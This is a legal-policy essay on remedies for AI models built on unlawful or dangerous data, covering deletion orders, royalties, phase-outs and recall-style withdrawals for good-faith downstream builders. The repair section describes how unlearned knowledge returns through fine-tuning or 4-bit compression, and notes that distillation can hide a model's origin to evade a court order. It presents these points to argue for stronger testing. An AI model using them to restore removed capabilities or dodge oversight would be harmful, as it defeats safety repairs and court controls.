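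The court's discussion of hardship is the part relevant to builders. SCC Online's *Delhi HC’s Threefold Test for AI Training* explains that ANI had once offered OpenAI a license for $7.5 million. The judge reasoned that ANI's loss therefore had a price, so money could compensate ANI if it won at trial. Money could not compensate OpenAI in the same way for an injunction's effect on its services. He also found that an injunction would irreparably injure the public, including millions of ChatGPT users in India, many of whom pay nothing, and would hold back AI development there.

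This is useful but not strong support for counting third parties. The judge thought ANI had no prima facie case, so he would presumably have refused the injunction even if ChatGPT had few users. He said expressly that all of his findings were provisional, and Hindustan Times reported that the main suit would continue from September 11. He was thinking mostly of ordinary users, not businesses that had built products on the model. Since he thought the training was probably lawful, the decision does not show how much public harm would matter after a court had found a violation.

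Whether money is an adequate remedy also depends on the type of claim. ANI sells news and had stated its price, but a patient whose records ended up in a training set usually hasn't offered anyone a license and may not think money can repair the harm of exposure.

Where money is an adequate remedy, it can compensate the injured party without disrupting the model's users. According to Hindustan Times, the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each affected work, and to destroy the pirated material. Neither term takes a model away from Anthropic's customers.

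### How many businesses depend on a model

These arguments assume that a broad order would hurt many businesses. Popular models do have many derivatives. Wilf-Townsend writes that there are millions of copies of Meta's open-weight Llama model and that tens of thousands of developers have made their own software with it. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. It traced which models came from which and found sprawling families that varied widely in size.

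But these studies count files, and most of the files are not products. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that more than 70 percent of some 348,000 models on Hugging Face had no downloads, while 1 percent accounted for 99 percent of downloads. If the Qwen derivatives followed the same pattern, about 1,000 of the 100,000 would account for nearly all the downloads. Many derivatives are also the same model in another format. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 2.2 billion downloads, describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's base models.

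Download counts also don't measure how many users a model has. One company's servers may download the same model repeatedly, and another company may download it once and serve thousands of customers.

These figures leave out many of the businesses that matter most. A has no reason to publish its clinic software on Hugging Face, and a company that pays to use a hosted model will not appear there either. So a count of derivatives probably overstates how many people have a serious reliance interest in the listed models, and it misses an unknown number of private products. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many businesses would lose a product if a court ordered a major model family deleted.

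Some businesses may not know that they depend on a model. Lee adapts an example of a shop whose security camera sends video to an outside service that detects faces. That service passes the faces to another company, which compares them with a database. The shop may never have heard of the second company or the developer whose model that company uses. If that model goes offline, the shop's system stops working.

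To find such connections, Lee borrows the "scream test" from software engineers. When engineers don't know who relies on a service, they switch it off briefly and see who complains. Microsoft has used the test to find servers that nobody needed anymore.

A court could learn something about who depends on a hosted model from a scream test, which means shutting the model off temporarily to see who complains. This would be risky if clinics were among the users, and it would miss a business that uses the model only at the end of each month if the test ran at another time. The test does not work at all for downloaded weights, because A's copy keeps running when the developer's servers go down. Asking the developer for its customer list and giving those customers time to respond would be safer, although it would find only customers the developer knows about.

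### What it costs to switch

How much a business loses depends on how it used the model. Lee compares two products based on ChatGPT. One relies only on a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives each time it runs, so replacing ChatGPT with another general-purpose chatbot would probably be fairly simple. The other uses a fine-tuned model, which she expects would cost much more to replace.

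| Product | What the builder still has after deletion | What the builder must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses prompts only | Its prompts and the software around the model | Adapt the prompts to another model and test them |
| Fine-tuned model (firm A) | Its software and its own training examples | Choose a new base model, fine-tune it and test it |
| Student model from a vendor (firm B) | Its software | Buy or commission a replacement and test it |

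The fine-tuner loses more because its adjustments to one base model (the Δ in W + Δ) generally will not work on another. But A can keep its clinical notes and use them to train a replacement. Thomson Reuters made its legal assistant CoCounsel by fine-tuning GPT-4 with more than 30,000 legal questions, according to Lee. The company would still have those questions if GPT-4 disappeared. A builder that trained on the deleted model's answers would be worse off, because a broad order might cover those answers too.

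The computing may be cheap. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni, Holtzman and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights in 24 hours on a single graphics processor. For a company like A, the larger cost is probably checking that the new version is safe and accurate enough for clinics, and losing sales in the meantime.

Suppose that A needs $150,000 and four months to replace its model, and loses $60,000 for every month its software is offline. An immediate order would cost A $390,000. With four months' notice, A could replace the model while the old version was still running and would lose only the $150,000. Both figures are far below the software's $2 million value. A would lose all of that value only if it could not find a suitable replacement or could not afford to wait for one. So critics of broad orders are right that innocent builders would lose money, but they exaggerate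 if they assume that every builder would lose its business.

### What users lost when companies withdrew models or features

Several companies have recently withdrawn models or features that other people relied on. No court ordered these withdrawals, but they give some idea of what a deletion order might do.

Udio, which generates songs from written descriptions, settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group in October 2025 and agreed to launch a new service, trained on licensed music, in 2026. It immediately stopped users from downloading their songs. After complaints, it gave them 48 hours in early November to save what they had already made. After that, they could still create and play songs on Udio's site but could not download them. This was a small loss for people making music for fun, but a serious one for those who had paid for the service in order to release songs or use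 them in videos.

Its competitor Suno settled with Warner Music Group a month later. The companies said Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Free users would no longer be able to download songs, and most paying users would have a monthly download limit but could buy more. Users would have time to prepare, and the service would continue, but songs from the new models might not sound like songs from the old ones.

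No one appears to have published an estimate of what either change cost users in money.

The third example directly affects a business, Cursor, which makes a popular tool for writing software with AI models. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the company, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed a cutoff date of November 12, 76 days after the announcement. Cursor also offered models from other developers, so its users stood to lose some of their choices but not the whole tool. A company whose product relied on OpenAI alone would have had 76 days to replace its model.

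All three examples suggest that notice and the availability of substitutes matter a great deal, but a broad court order would probably be more disruptive than they suggest. Udio and Suno could keep operating because they negotiated the terms, and Cursor could turn to OpenAI's competitors. An order against a whole model family would also remove its derivatives, some of which might have been a builder's most convenient substitutes.

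### Would this reward builders for not asking?

If good faith protects a builder, a company that never asks where a model came from might look more innocent than one that asks. Developers with doubtful data would welcome customers who don't ask.

Section 51 of the Restatement partly addresses this problem by treating anyone who acts "despite a known risk" of violating the claimant's rights as a conscious wrongdoer. A builder that suspects something is wrong and decides not to look is therefore not an innocent recipient. A builder with good reason to know of the wrong is not acting in good faith, even if it never asked.

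Builders who were merely careless are a harder case. Wilf-Townsend says that a lack of culpability should weigh against deletion for both innocent and "merely negligent" defendants, but he also gives weight to evidence that a company took care. Courts would need to treat careful companies better than careless ones, because A gains nothing by asking questions if it keeps its software either way. If A can keep the software only after making reasonable inquiries, spending $2,000 on them is worthwhile to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $2 million.

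But a builder can only learn what others disclose. Laufer and colleagues found that the licenses on derivative models often become more permissive than the original license allows, and that the descriptions published with them become shorter and more automated. Longpre and colleagues found that developers of open models now disclose less about their training data than they used to. B could have read everything its vendor published without learning which model was the teacher.

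If a court treated a developer's silence about its data as a warning, hardly anyone who builds on open-weight models would count as innocent. But ignoring the silence would give developers even less reason to disclose anything. It would be fairer to expect builders to ask questions that somebody can realistically answer, such as what the base model was and whether the vendor will guarantee its origin in writing. A vendor's refusal to answer would count against a builder that bought the model anyway.

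The people a model harms can be innocent too, however careful the builder was. If a model exposes someone's private information and nothing can stop users from retrieving it, Wilf-Townsend thinks the balance of hardships may favor that person, even if the defendant had no reason to suspect the data and retraining would be extremely expensive. If A's software had that flaw and A could continue unchanged, the person exposed would bear the loss without ever having had a chance to ask where the model came from.

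## The case for letting good-faith builders continue on conditions

A court that finds someone's private records inside firm A's clinic software has options between ordering the software deleted and leaving it alone. It could let A continue on condition that A pays for what it uses, repairs the model, or stops using it by a fixed date. It could also combine these conditions, for example by requiring A to pay a royalty until a replacement is ready.

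This compromise has precedents. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with people who innocently build on land, timber, secrets or stories that turn out to belong to someone else, and many of their solutions let the builder keep the result and pay for it.

### Stopping a use and being paid for it

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a 1972 law-review article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, distinguishes two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, nobody may use what is yours unless you agree to a price. Under a liability rule, someone may use it without your agreement but has to pay a price that a court or another official sets. For example, a homeowner can refuse to sell her garden to a neighbor at any price, but the government can take it for a road as long as it pays the market value.

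A deletion order follows the property rule. The claimant can insist on deletion or sell its consent for as much as the developer will pay, which makes hold-up possible. If a court lets A continue for a fee, the claimant cannot use the threat of deletion to demand more. The fee depends on the data's value, and the $2 million value of A's software matters only to the extent that the data contributed to it.

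The drawback is that the claimant loses the power to refuse, which may have mattered more than the money to someone who never wanted their records or songs in a model. So it matters a great deal who qualifies for this treatment, and from what date.

### Footings and barrel hoops

In *Golden Press, Inc. v. Rylands* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1951), a company had put up a 160-foot-long business building next to its neighbors' land. The wall stayed on the company's side, but part of the concrete footing beneath it stuck out two to three and a half inches into their land, seven to nine feet underground. The trial court ordered the company to remove the footing. The neighbors would not let the company chip it off from their side and wanted it removed from the company's side, even if that meant tearing down the wall.

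The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed the order and left the neighbors to seek damages. It calculated that if the company had taken the whole strip of land, the strip would have been worth about $55. It held that a court may refuse to order removal if the encroachment is unintentional and slight, the owner can still use the land, money can fairly compensate for the small damage, and removal would cause grave hardship. Someone who deliberately builds on another person's land may have to restore it whatever the cost.

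The neighbors complained while the company was still building, but the company remained in good faith because it had hired a surveyor, had the line checked again and moved its forms. The court also noted that the neighbors did not go to court until the wall was finished. The same reasoning would favor A if it received a letter claiming that its base model was unlawful, investigated and acted on what it found, but not if it ignored the letter.

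The law of accession deals with movable property. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man cut down someone else's trees, believing he had permission, and made them into barrel hoops. The timber was worth about $25 and the hoops about $700. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that he could keep the hoops if he had acted in good faith, but would owe the value of the timber. The hoops were worth about 28 times as much as the timber, which is similar to A's case, where the software is worth 20 times as much as the unlawful data contributed to it.

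Neither case is a perfect analogy for a model, because A can copy its software for any number of clinics, while a footing stays in one place and a hoop contains a fixed amount of wood.

### Statutes that let innocent users pay

Legislatures have written similar rules for less tangible property. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 cover people who receive a business secret without knowing it was obtained unlawfully. Section 907 of title 17 of the US Code protects innocent buyers of computer chips with a copied layout.

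Two other rules apply when legal rights change. Section 104A of title 17 of the U.S. Code, *Copyright in restored works*, covers certain foreign works that anyone in the United States could use freely until Congress gave them copyright in the 1990s. Section 252 of title 35 applies when the Patent Office corrects and reissues a patent, sometimes with new claims that cover products the original did not.

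| Rule | Who qualifies | Cut-off date | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Trade Secrets Act, section 2(b) | Someone whose change of position would make a ban inequitable | Before they knew, or had reason to know, of the misappropriation | In exceptional circumstances, a reasonable royalty for no longer than a court could have banned the use |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive, article 13(3) | Someone who would suffer disproportionate harm from a ban, if money would reasonably satisfy the injured party | They neither knew nor should have known of the wrong when they used the secret | Compensation of no more than the license fee for the period a ban could have covered |
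| 17 U.S.C. 907 | A good-faith buyer of chips, and anyone who buys them from that buyer | Only chips bought before notice | Nothing for chips resold before notice, and a reasonable royalty on each one resold after it |
| 17 U.S.C. 104A | A "reliance party" who was already using the foreign work or had copies of it | Before the work's home country became eligible; for most derivative works, before December 8, 1994 | Twelve months from notice for ordinary uses; for derivative works, the rest of the copyright term in return for reasonable compensation |
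| 35 U.S.C. 252 | Someone who had made, bought or used the product, or made substantial preparations | Before the patent was reissued | They may use or sell the specific items they already have, unless these infringe a claim carried over from the original patent; a court may allow more on fair terms |

The trade secret rules are the closest to A's position, because they cover a user who did not know about a wrong that existed all along. They could apply directly if, for example, an employee stole the base model's weights from another laboratory and the developer released them as its own work. A would then be using a stolen secret, and section 2(b) would let a court charge A a royalty if A had built its product before it had reason to suspect the theft. But the Act treats this as exceptional, so A could not count on it. The European directive does not use the word "exceptional", and one of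 its recitals describes someone who acquires a secret in good faith and learns of the wrong later. However, the directive still leaves the decision to the judge.

Sections 104A and 252 support A less than their generous terms suggest, because they mainly protect people who did something lawful before the law or the patent changed. But A's base model was unlawful from the start, and its developer knew it.

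Firm B, which bought its student model from a vendor, looks more like the innocent buyer of chips. But a stock of chips runs out, and section 907 does not cover chips bought after notice. B can copy its model at almost no cost, so a royalty "on each unit" would not end the use. A court would have to set its own limit, such as letting B serve only the customers it had on the day it received notice.

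Sections 907 and 104A also protect some people further down the chain, including a reliance party's successors and licensees. A's clinics would need similar protection, because otherwise each could face the claim that A had just settled.

None of these rules would help firm C. It started building after the court had published its order, so it made its whole investment with notice of it.

### *Rear Window*

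A court can also let a use continue when no statute requires it to. Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* was based on a short story that Cornell Woolrich published in 1942. Woolrich had also agreed to give the filmmakers the rights for the copyright's second term, but he died before he could renew the copyright. Sheldon Abend, a literary agent, bought the renewed copyright and sued when the film's owners released it again.

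In *Abend v. MCA* (1988), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the owners of *Rear Window* had infringed Abend's copyright in the story it was based on, but refused to ban the film. The court reasoned that much of the film's success was due to Hitchcock, his actors and others who had worked on it, and that a ban would do the owners a great injustice and keep a classic film from the public. It thought money could compensate Abend and sent the case back to decide how much he should receive. The Supreme Court affirmed the finding of infringement in *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), and four years later it cited the Ninth Circuit's refusal as an example in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*.

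The Ninth Circuit's *Rear Window* decision helps A because the court weighed how much the later creators had contributed and how much the public would lose. But the film's owners knew of the claim. Abend had objected to a television broadcast in 1971, and the owners apparently went ahead in the early 1980s because another appeals court had since interpreted the law in their favor. A developer could therefore cite *Rear Window* too, and argue that its engineers and computers contributed far more to the model than any single dataset did. To treat A better than the developer, a court would have to rely on A's good faith, which the Ninth Circuit's reasoning did not require.

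### What A might pay

Section 104A is unusually specific about how a court should set the price if the parties cannot agree. The court has to consider any harm to the original work's market or value, and the relative contributions of the original author and the person who built on it.

To apply this to A, suppose that its software earns $60,000 a month before any royalty. As in the earlier example, a twentieth of its value comes from the unlawful data. Suppose also that the software does not compete with anything the claimants sell, so there is no market harm to add. All of these figures are illustrative. The royalty would be:

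$60,000 × 1/20 = $3,000 a month

That comes to $36,000 a year. It gives the claimants all the value the data contributed, which is probably more than they could have negotiated, since a licensee normally expects to keep part of the gain.

A could instead replace the model for $150,000. Ignoring interest, 50 months of royalties would add up to that amount. A should replace the model if it expects to sell the software for longer than that, and otherwise pay the royalty. A royalty at the right level can therefore lead some builders to stop using a tainted model without an order to do so.

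The result depends heavily on the rule, though. Under the European directive, A would owe no more than the license fee it would have paid for permission. In the earlier example, that fee was $5,000 in total. Under the first method, A would pay that much in less than two months.

The money also has to reach the right people. A collecting society, which licenses works on behalf of many songwriters and publishers, can divide a royalty among its members. But if the unlawful data came from 10,000 patients, each would be owed $3.60 a year, and finding each patient would probably cost more.

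US law also presents an obstacle. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, argue that courts could make AI developers give up the benefit they got from data without having to label the use wrongful. But they note that US courts often dismiss such claims when the data is copyrighted, because federal copyright law already covers unauthorized copying and displaces the state-law claim. English law lets a claimant bring both an unjust enrichment claim and a copyright claim. In *Millette v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff tried to avoid the problem by claiming unjust enrichment alone. If US courts keep dismissing these claims, a copyright owner who wants a royalty from A will usually have to show that A itself infringed the copyright.

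### Time to switch

A phase-out gives the builder a fixed period in which to replace the model. In the earlier example, four months' notice cut A's cost from $390,000 to $150,000. If A also paid the $3,000 monthly royalty during that period, its total cost would be $162,000, and the claimants would receive $12,000 for the delay. A court could also forbid A to take on new clinics during the phase-out.

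American courts have done something similar for patents. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit largely upheld an order against Qualcomm, whose phone chips infringed Broadcom's patents. The order let Qualcomm keep supplying its existing customers until the end of January 2009 as long as it paid a royalty. This gave phone makers time to change the products they had designed around the chips. A builder that depends on a hosted model is in much the same position as those phone makers.

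A German court recently refused OpenAI this kind of delay. GEMA, a German collecting society, had sued because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Munich's regional trial court (LG München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favor on November 11, 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics and that this amounted to copying them. It banned OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its models and from reproducing them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

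OpenAI asked for six months to comply. German courts can allow an *Aufbrauchfrist*, a grace period that normally lets a business use up its stock, if an immediate ban would be disproportionately harmful and the delay would not be unreasonable for the rights holder. The court refused because OpenAI had known of the infringement for more than a year, since GEMA sent it a warning letter on November 6, 2024. OpenAI said it needed six months to train a new model, so it could already have trained one by then.

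OpenAI also argued that its technology mattered to education, research and the economy. The court replied that it could consider the interests of outsiders only indirectly, that OpenAI was not the only supplier of such models, and that OpenAI could avoid the ban by taking a license. OpenAI also had not shown that it would suffer any special hardship.

OpenAI also could not pay instead of complying. Section 100 of the German Copyright Act allows this only for infringers who did not act deliberately or negligently and who would suffer disproportionate harm from a ban. The court found OpenAI at least negligent, because a 2021 study co-written by an OpenAI employee had shown that an earlier OpenAI model had memorized training data. The court accepted that the highest courts had not yet settled the copyright questions, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

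OpenAI appealed, and a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In the meantime, GEMA could enforce each of the two bans if it put up €200,000 as security. OpenAI had wanted a much larger sum, to cover about 18 months of lost profits. The court thought it could count six months at most, again because OpenAI could train a new model in that time, and that OpenAI had not substantiated the losses anyway.

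A would have a better case for a grace period than OpenAI did, because it received no warning letter and cannot train a new base model by itself. But the court counted time from the first warning, not from the judgment, so if A received a warning letter and waited to see who won, it might have no grace period left. German law also requires anyone who uses copyrighted works to check carefully that they have the right to do so. If A downloaded a model whose developer had disclosed nothing about its training data, a German court might find A negligent too, and then A could not use section 100.

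### Repairing the model

Payment does nothing for a patient whose records A's software can still reveal. For that, A has to repair or replace the model.

The lightest repair is a filter, a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks those containing, say, a patient's name or part of a protected text. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without it. A filter therefore works best if A keeps the model on its own servers and the clinics see only the answers. Even then, it will miss some answers it should block. LG München I recorded that researchers had not yet found a way to stop models from reproducing training data in response to every possible prompt. It also held that as few as 15 words of one song were protected, so a filter that looked only for long passages would not be enough.

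A filter would also fail to satisfy the whole Munich order. It might stop ChatGPT from reciting the lyrics, but the court had separately banned the copy inside the model. GEMA made the same distinction in its later suit against the song generator Suno. According to the July 2026 judgment of LG München I (2026), GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards addressed the model's output and not what it had memorized.

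A can also train the model further on examples in which it declines to reveal records. This changes how the model behaves but can leave much of the information in the weights.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove that information, ideally leaving a model no different from one trained without the data. The obvious way is to retrain the model from the beginning, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. To remove a record, it retrains only the model trained on that record. But the developer has to plan for this before training, and the method does not help with a large language model that already exists.

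Most unlearning methods for language models are approximate. They continue training the model so that it gets worse on the data it should forget but stays good at everything else. In a typical version, the training adjusts the weights θ to minimize:

L_keep(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

Here L_keep is the model's average error on the data it should still handle well, L_forget is its average error on the data it should forget, and λ sets how strongly training favors forgetting.

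A usually can't do this, because it has never had the unlawful data. Sending A thousands of patient records so it could remove them from its model would only spread them further. The developer or a court-appointed expert would have to repair the base model, and A would then have to fine-tune the repaired version.

That last step may undo the repair. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu, Wu and Smith took models that had gone through unlearning and trained them on small amounts of loosely related material. Public medical articles were enough to make one model give hazardous biological information again, and general facts about Harry Potter made another recite text from the books. A fine-tunes on clinical notes, so it could unintentionally bring back medical records that the model had unlearned.

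Other work from 2025 found similar weaknesses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues restored much of the knowledge without further training, by ordinary compression to 4 bits per weight. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness, models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before compression and 83 percent after it.

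Distillation is a more promising approach. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce W. Lee and colleagues, reports that a new student trained on the answers of an unlearned model picks up that model's behavior but not the abilities still hidden in its weights. The paper also introduces a version in which the student starts as a partly scrambled copy of the model rather than from scratch. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computing. That result comes from simple language and arithmetic tasks, and the method needs so much computing that the developer, not A, would have to carry it out.

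A developer can use distillation to hide a model's origin and evade an order, but can also use it to repair the model. An order that banned every model distilled from the original would rule out what may be one of the better repairs.

A court therefore shouldn't accept a repair just because the model no longer gives the wrong answers. If A gives its weights to clinics, an independent tester should also fine-tune and compress the repaired model to see whether the records come back. If the weights stay on A's servers, the clinics can't fine-tune or compress the model, so the tester can concentrate on prompts. The model would need a new test each time A updated it.

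### Objections to letting builders pay

One objection is that payment turns a violation into a license. When an innocent infringer pays under section 100, German law treats the owner as having consented to the normal use of the work. If every infringer had this option, companies would have good reason to take data first and pay later.

The cut-off dates deal with most of this problem. A company that plans to use unlawful data cannot qualify, because it knows about the wrong before it invests. The developer might still benefit indirectly if its existing customers could keep using its model. A can try to put the cost on the wrongdoer by recovering the royalty it pays from the developer, but this works only if the developer is solvent and A has a legal claim against it. A may not have a claim, because open-weight licenses usually disclaim all warranties.

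Courts also disagree about whether damages are enough when the rightsholder is willing to license. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court thought that ANI's offer of a license put a price on its loss. A week later, LG München I took the opposite view in the Suno case when it applied American law to copying in the United States. It reasoned that damages could compensate GEMA for the past, but that nobody could predict how often Suno would reproduce the songs in future. GEMA's willingness to license them did not change this, because a license also sets the duration, place and kind of use.

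A German trial court's reading of American law does not bind American courts. Suno was also much less sympathetic than A, since it had bypassed YouTube's technical protections to copy the songs. But the point about licenses is good. If a court makes a claimant accept payment from A, it should also set the other terms and limit A to its existing product for a fixed time.

Some people, such as patients whose records a model exposes, would not accept any amount of money to let the exposure continue. The court should then require repair or a quick phase-out, and payment should cover only the harm that has already happened. If the software exposes patients now and a filter can't stop it, A should take it offline until it has a replacement, even though A then bears the loss for a wrong it did not commit. Payment is also inadequate when a model is dangerous no matter who uses it.

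Finally, courts may set the wrong price. In *Paice v. Toyota*, a patent case about hybrid cars, a Texas court refused to ban sales and in 2006 set a continuing royalty of $25 per vehicle. The Federal Circuit sent the decision back because the judge had not explained the figure, and in 2009 he raised it to about $98 for the same patent and the same cars. Pricing one dataset's contribution to a model, and then that model's contribution to another product, would be harder.

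But the threat of an injunction can lead to worse prices. A royalty wrong by a factor of four is still more accurate than the $500,000 settlement of a $1,000 claim in the hold-up example. And if a court sets the royalty far too high, A can limit its loss by replacing the model.

The claimants have no such protection if the court charges too little. If the right royalty for A's software were $12,000 a month rather than $3,000, they would lose $108,000 for every year that A continued, but only $36,000 over a four-month phase-out. The less confident a court is about the price, the stronger the case for letting A continue only until it can switch.

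## The case for withdrawing dangerous models whoever holds them

A royalty compensates the people whose data went into a model, but it does not make the model safer. Suppose the developer in the running example had trained its model on lawful data, and testers later found that it gives reliable instructions for making a poison gas. Firm A downloaded the weights in good faith, and its clinics still depend on the software, but A's good faith would not stop someone who got hold of its copy from obtaining those instructions.

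On this view, good faith should protect a builder when the only complaint is about how the developer made the model, but it should not entitle anyone to keep a model that is itself dangerous.

### Deletion because of what a model does

Lee divides model deletion into two remedies. Data-based deletion targets a model because of how its developer trained it, largely regardless of what the model does. Use-based deletion targets a model because its use causes harm, even if the developer trained it lawfully. She connects data-based deletion with the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Use-based deletion is closer to consumer protection, and she compares it to a product recall.

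Lee's clearest case for use-based deletion is a tool Amazon built to screen résumés. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or mentioned certain women's colleges. Amazon edited the tool to ignore those terms, but could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and abandoned it. She thinks a deletion order would have suited this tool because it had only one foreseeable use and a less drastic fix might not have worked.

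When Lee wrote in 2025, nobody had obtained an order based purely on a model's use. The Rite Aid order came closest, but its deletion clause may not have covered the model that misidentified customers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide asked a federal court in Florida to order deletion, arguing in part that the chatbot was dangerous in foreseeable use. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on that argument.

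No purely use-based order seems to have followed by December 2026. In August, the podcast page for Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, still called deletion a "candidate remedy" for AI harms. This is only weak evidence that no such order exists, since a settlement on such terms could easily escape notice. For now, anyone asking a US court for this kind of order has to argue from other areas of law.

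### Innocent owners and contraband

Forfeiture law distinguishes tainted property from dangerous property in much the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Asset Forfeiture* lists three grounds for government confiscation of property: possessing it is illegal, it is the proceeds of a crime, or somebody used it to commit one. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, which is why some cases have names like *United States v. $52,000.00*. The owner need not have committed any crime.

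Section 983(d) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects innocent owners in these cases. People who acquired the property after the crime must prove that they bought it in good faith and "for value", and that they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to believe that the government could take it. B could probably meet this test, because it paid a vendor for its student model. A might not, because it paid nothing for the weights.

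The protection does not apply if the property is "contraband or other property that it is illegal to possess". Under the same section, an agency that misses its deadline for notifying an owner of a seizure normally has to return the property, but it does not have to return contraband.

Contraband is a narrow category, so it supports the argument less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015) describes contraband in the strict sense as property "whose very possession has been outlawed". In *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965), the Supreme Court contrasted such property with a car that had carried untaxed liquor, because owning a car is not a crime. A general-purpose model that somebody used in a crime is like the car.

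A court can't turn a model into contraband by finding it dangerous, because a legislature has to ban possession first. Congress does not appear to have done so for the weights of any AI model. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, shows what a ban might look like. It contained an offense of possessing an image generator made or adapted to create sexual images of children. The offense depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do, so it would not cover a general-purpose model merely because someone could misuse it.

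Contraband law supports the principle that being innocent does not necessarily entitle someone to keep a dangerous thing, but it does not authorize a judge to apply that principle to A before a legislature has acted.

### How the Takata recall spread

Product recalls reach innocent owners without making it a crime to own the product, and the manufacturer need not have broken any law. The largest American recall involved airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. In some of them, the inflator, a metal canister of propellant that fills the bag in a crash, burst and threw fragments at the people in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, reported in its *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) that 220 confirmed ruptures in the United States had killed 11 people and injured at least 184 by December 2016.

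Lee reports that investigators thought the first Takata airbag rupture was an anomaly, and the recall began only after more ruptures showed a pattern. Recall law generally requires such a pattern because almost any product will occasionally fail. It does not require an explanation for the failures, and the first Takata recalls began before anyone had found the cause.

Waiting for inflators to fail before recalling them endangered drivers. NHTSA had not recalled the driver's inflator in the 2006 Ford Ranger, because that type had never ruptured in a testing program that included 1,900 tests. In December 2015 one ruptured and killed a driver in South Carolina. Takata started a recall of that type the next month.

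Three research organizations then found that years of moisture and changing temperatures had degraded the propellant in most of the inflators that burst. In May 2016, NHTSA and Takata agreed on a schedule to recall every front inflator of this kind that lacked a drying agent. Between November 2015 and late 2016, the number of inflators recalled or scheduled for recall rose from about 23 million to 61 million, and the number of carmakers involved from 12 to 19. NHTSA also kept the power to order a recall of the inflators with a drying agent if Takata did not show by the end of 2019 that they were safe.

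The airbag recall began with cars whose airbags had failed, then grew to include others that shared the mechanism that caused the failures. This is the most useful precedent for acting against a model before anyone has misused it. But the researchers could explain why an inflator would burst, whereas testers can often show that a model gives dangerous answers without being able to say much about when it will do so.

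Nobody could replace 61 million inflators at once. NHTSA had already concluded in 2015 that the ordinary recall process could not handle the danger, so it coordinated the carmakers' work itself. Its original order divided the cars into four priority groups, and the 2016 amendment divided them into twelve. The ranking depended mainly on the inflator's age, the climate where the car had been, and whether the inflator was on the driver's or passenger's side. Ridella explains in *Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* that an inflator that has spent eight or nine years in a place as hot and humid as Miami is more likely to rupture than one in a much newer car. As a temporary repair, some drivers received a new inflator of the same faulty design. Its fresh propellant made it safe for the time being, but they would have to return for another replacement.

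A court could stage the withdrawal of a model in a similar way. It could stop public downloads immediately and give A four months to switch, provided that A kept the weights on its own servers and filtered the model's answers in the meantime. A delay would be harder to justify for a holder that gives copies to its customers, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them any number of times, whereas a faulty inflator endangers the people in one car.

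### Who pays for a recall

The drivers did not pay for their new inflators. Federal law requires the manufacturer of a defective car to repair it, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation, and NHTSA told owners of the highest-risk cars to schedule a free repair. People can therefore be required to give something up without bearing the cost. This answers part of the case for sparing good-faith builders, which assumes that a builder who loses a model must also lose the money invested in it.

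The answer works better for A's clinics than for A, though. A clinic resembles a driver who bought a finished car. A chose a component and sold a product containing it, as the carmakers did. The carmakers hadn't made the inflators but still had to pay for the repairs. Lee cites an estimate that one part of the recall cost General Motors $1.2 billion, a third of its annual net income. If a court followed the comparison strictly, A would have to give its clinics replacement software at its own expense and then try to recover the money from the developer.

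That seems harsh on A, because General Motors was better able to protect itself by testing Takata's inflators and negotiating a warranty. The license for the weights A downloaded probably disclaimed every warranty, and A may have had no practical way to test for a capability unrelated to clinics. A fair recall scheme for models would let A recover its switching costs from the developer despite the disclaimer.

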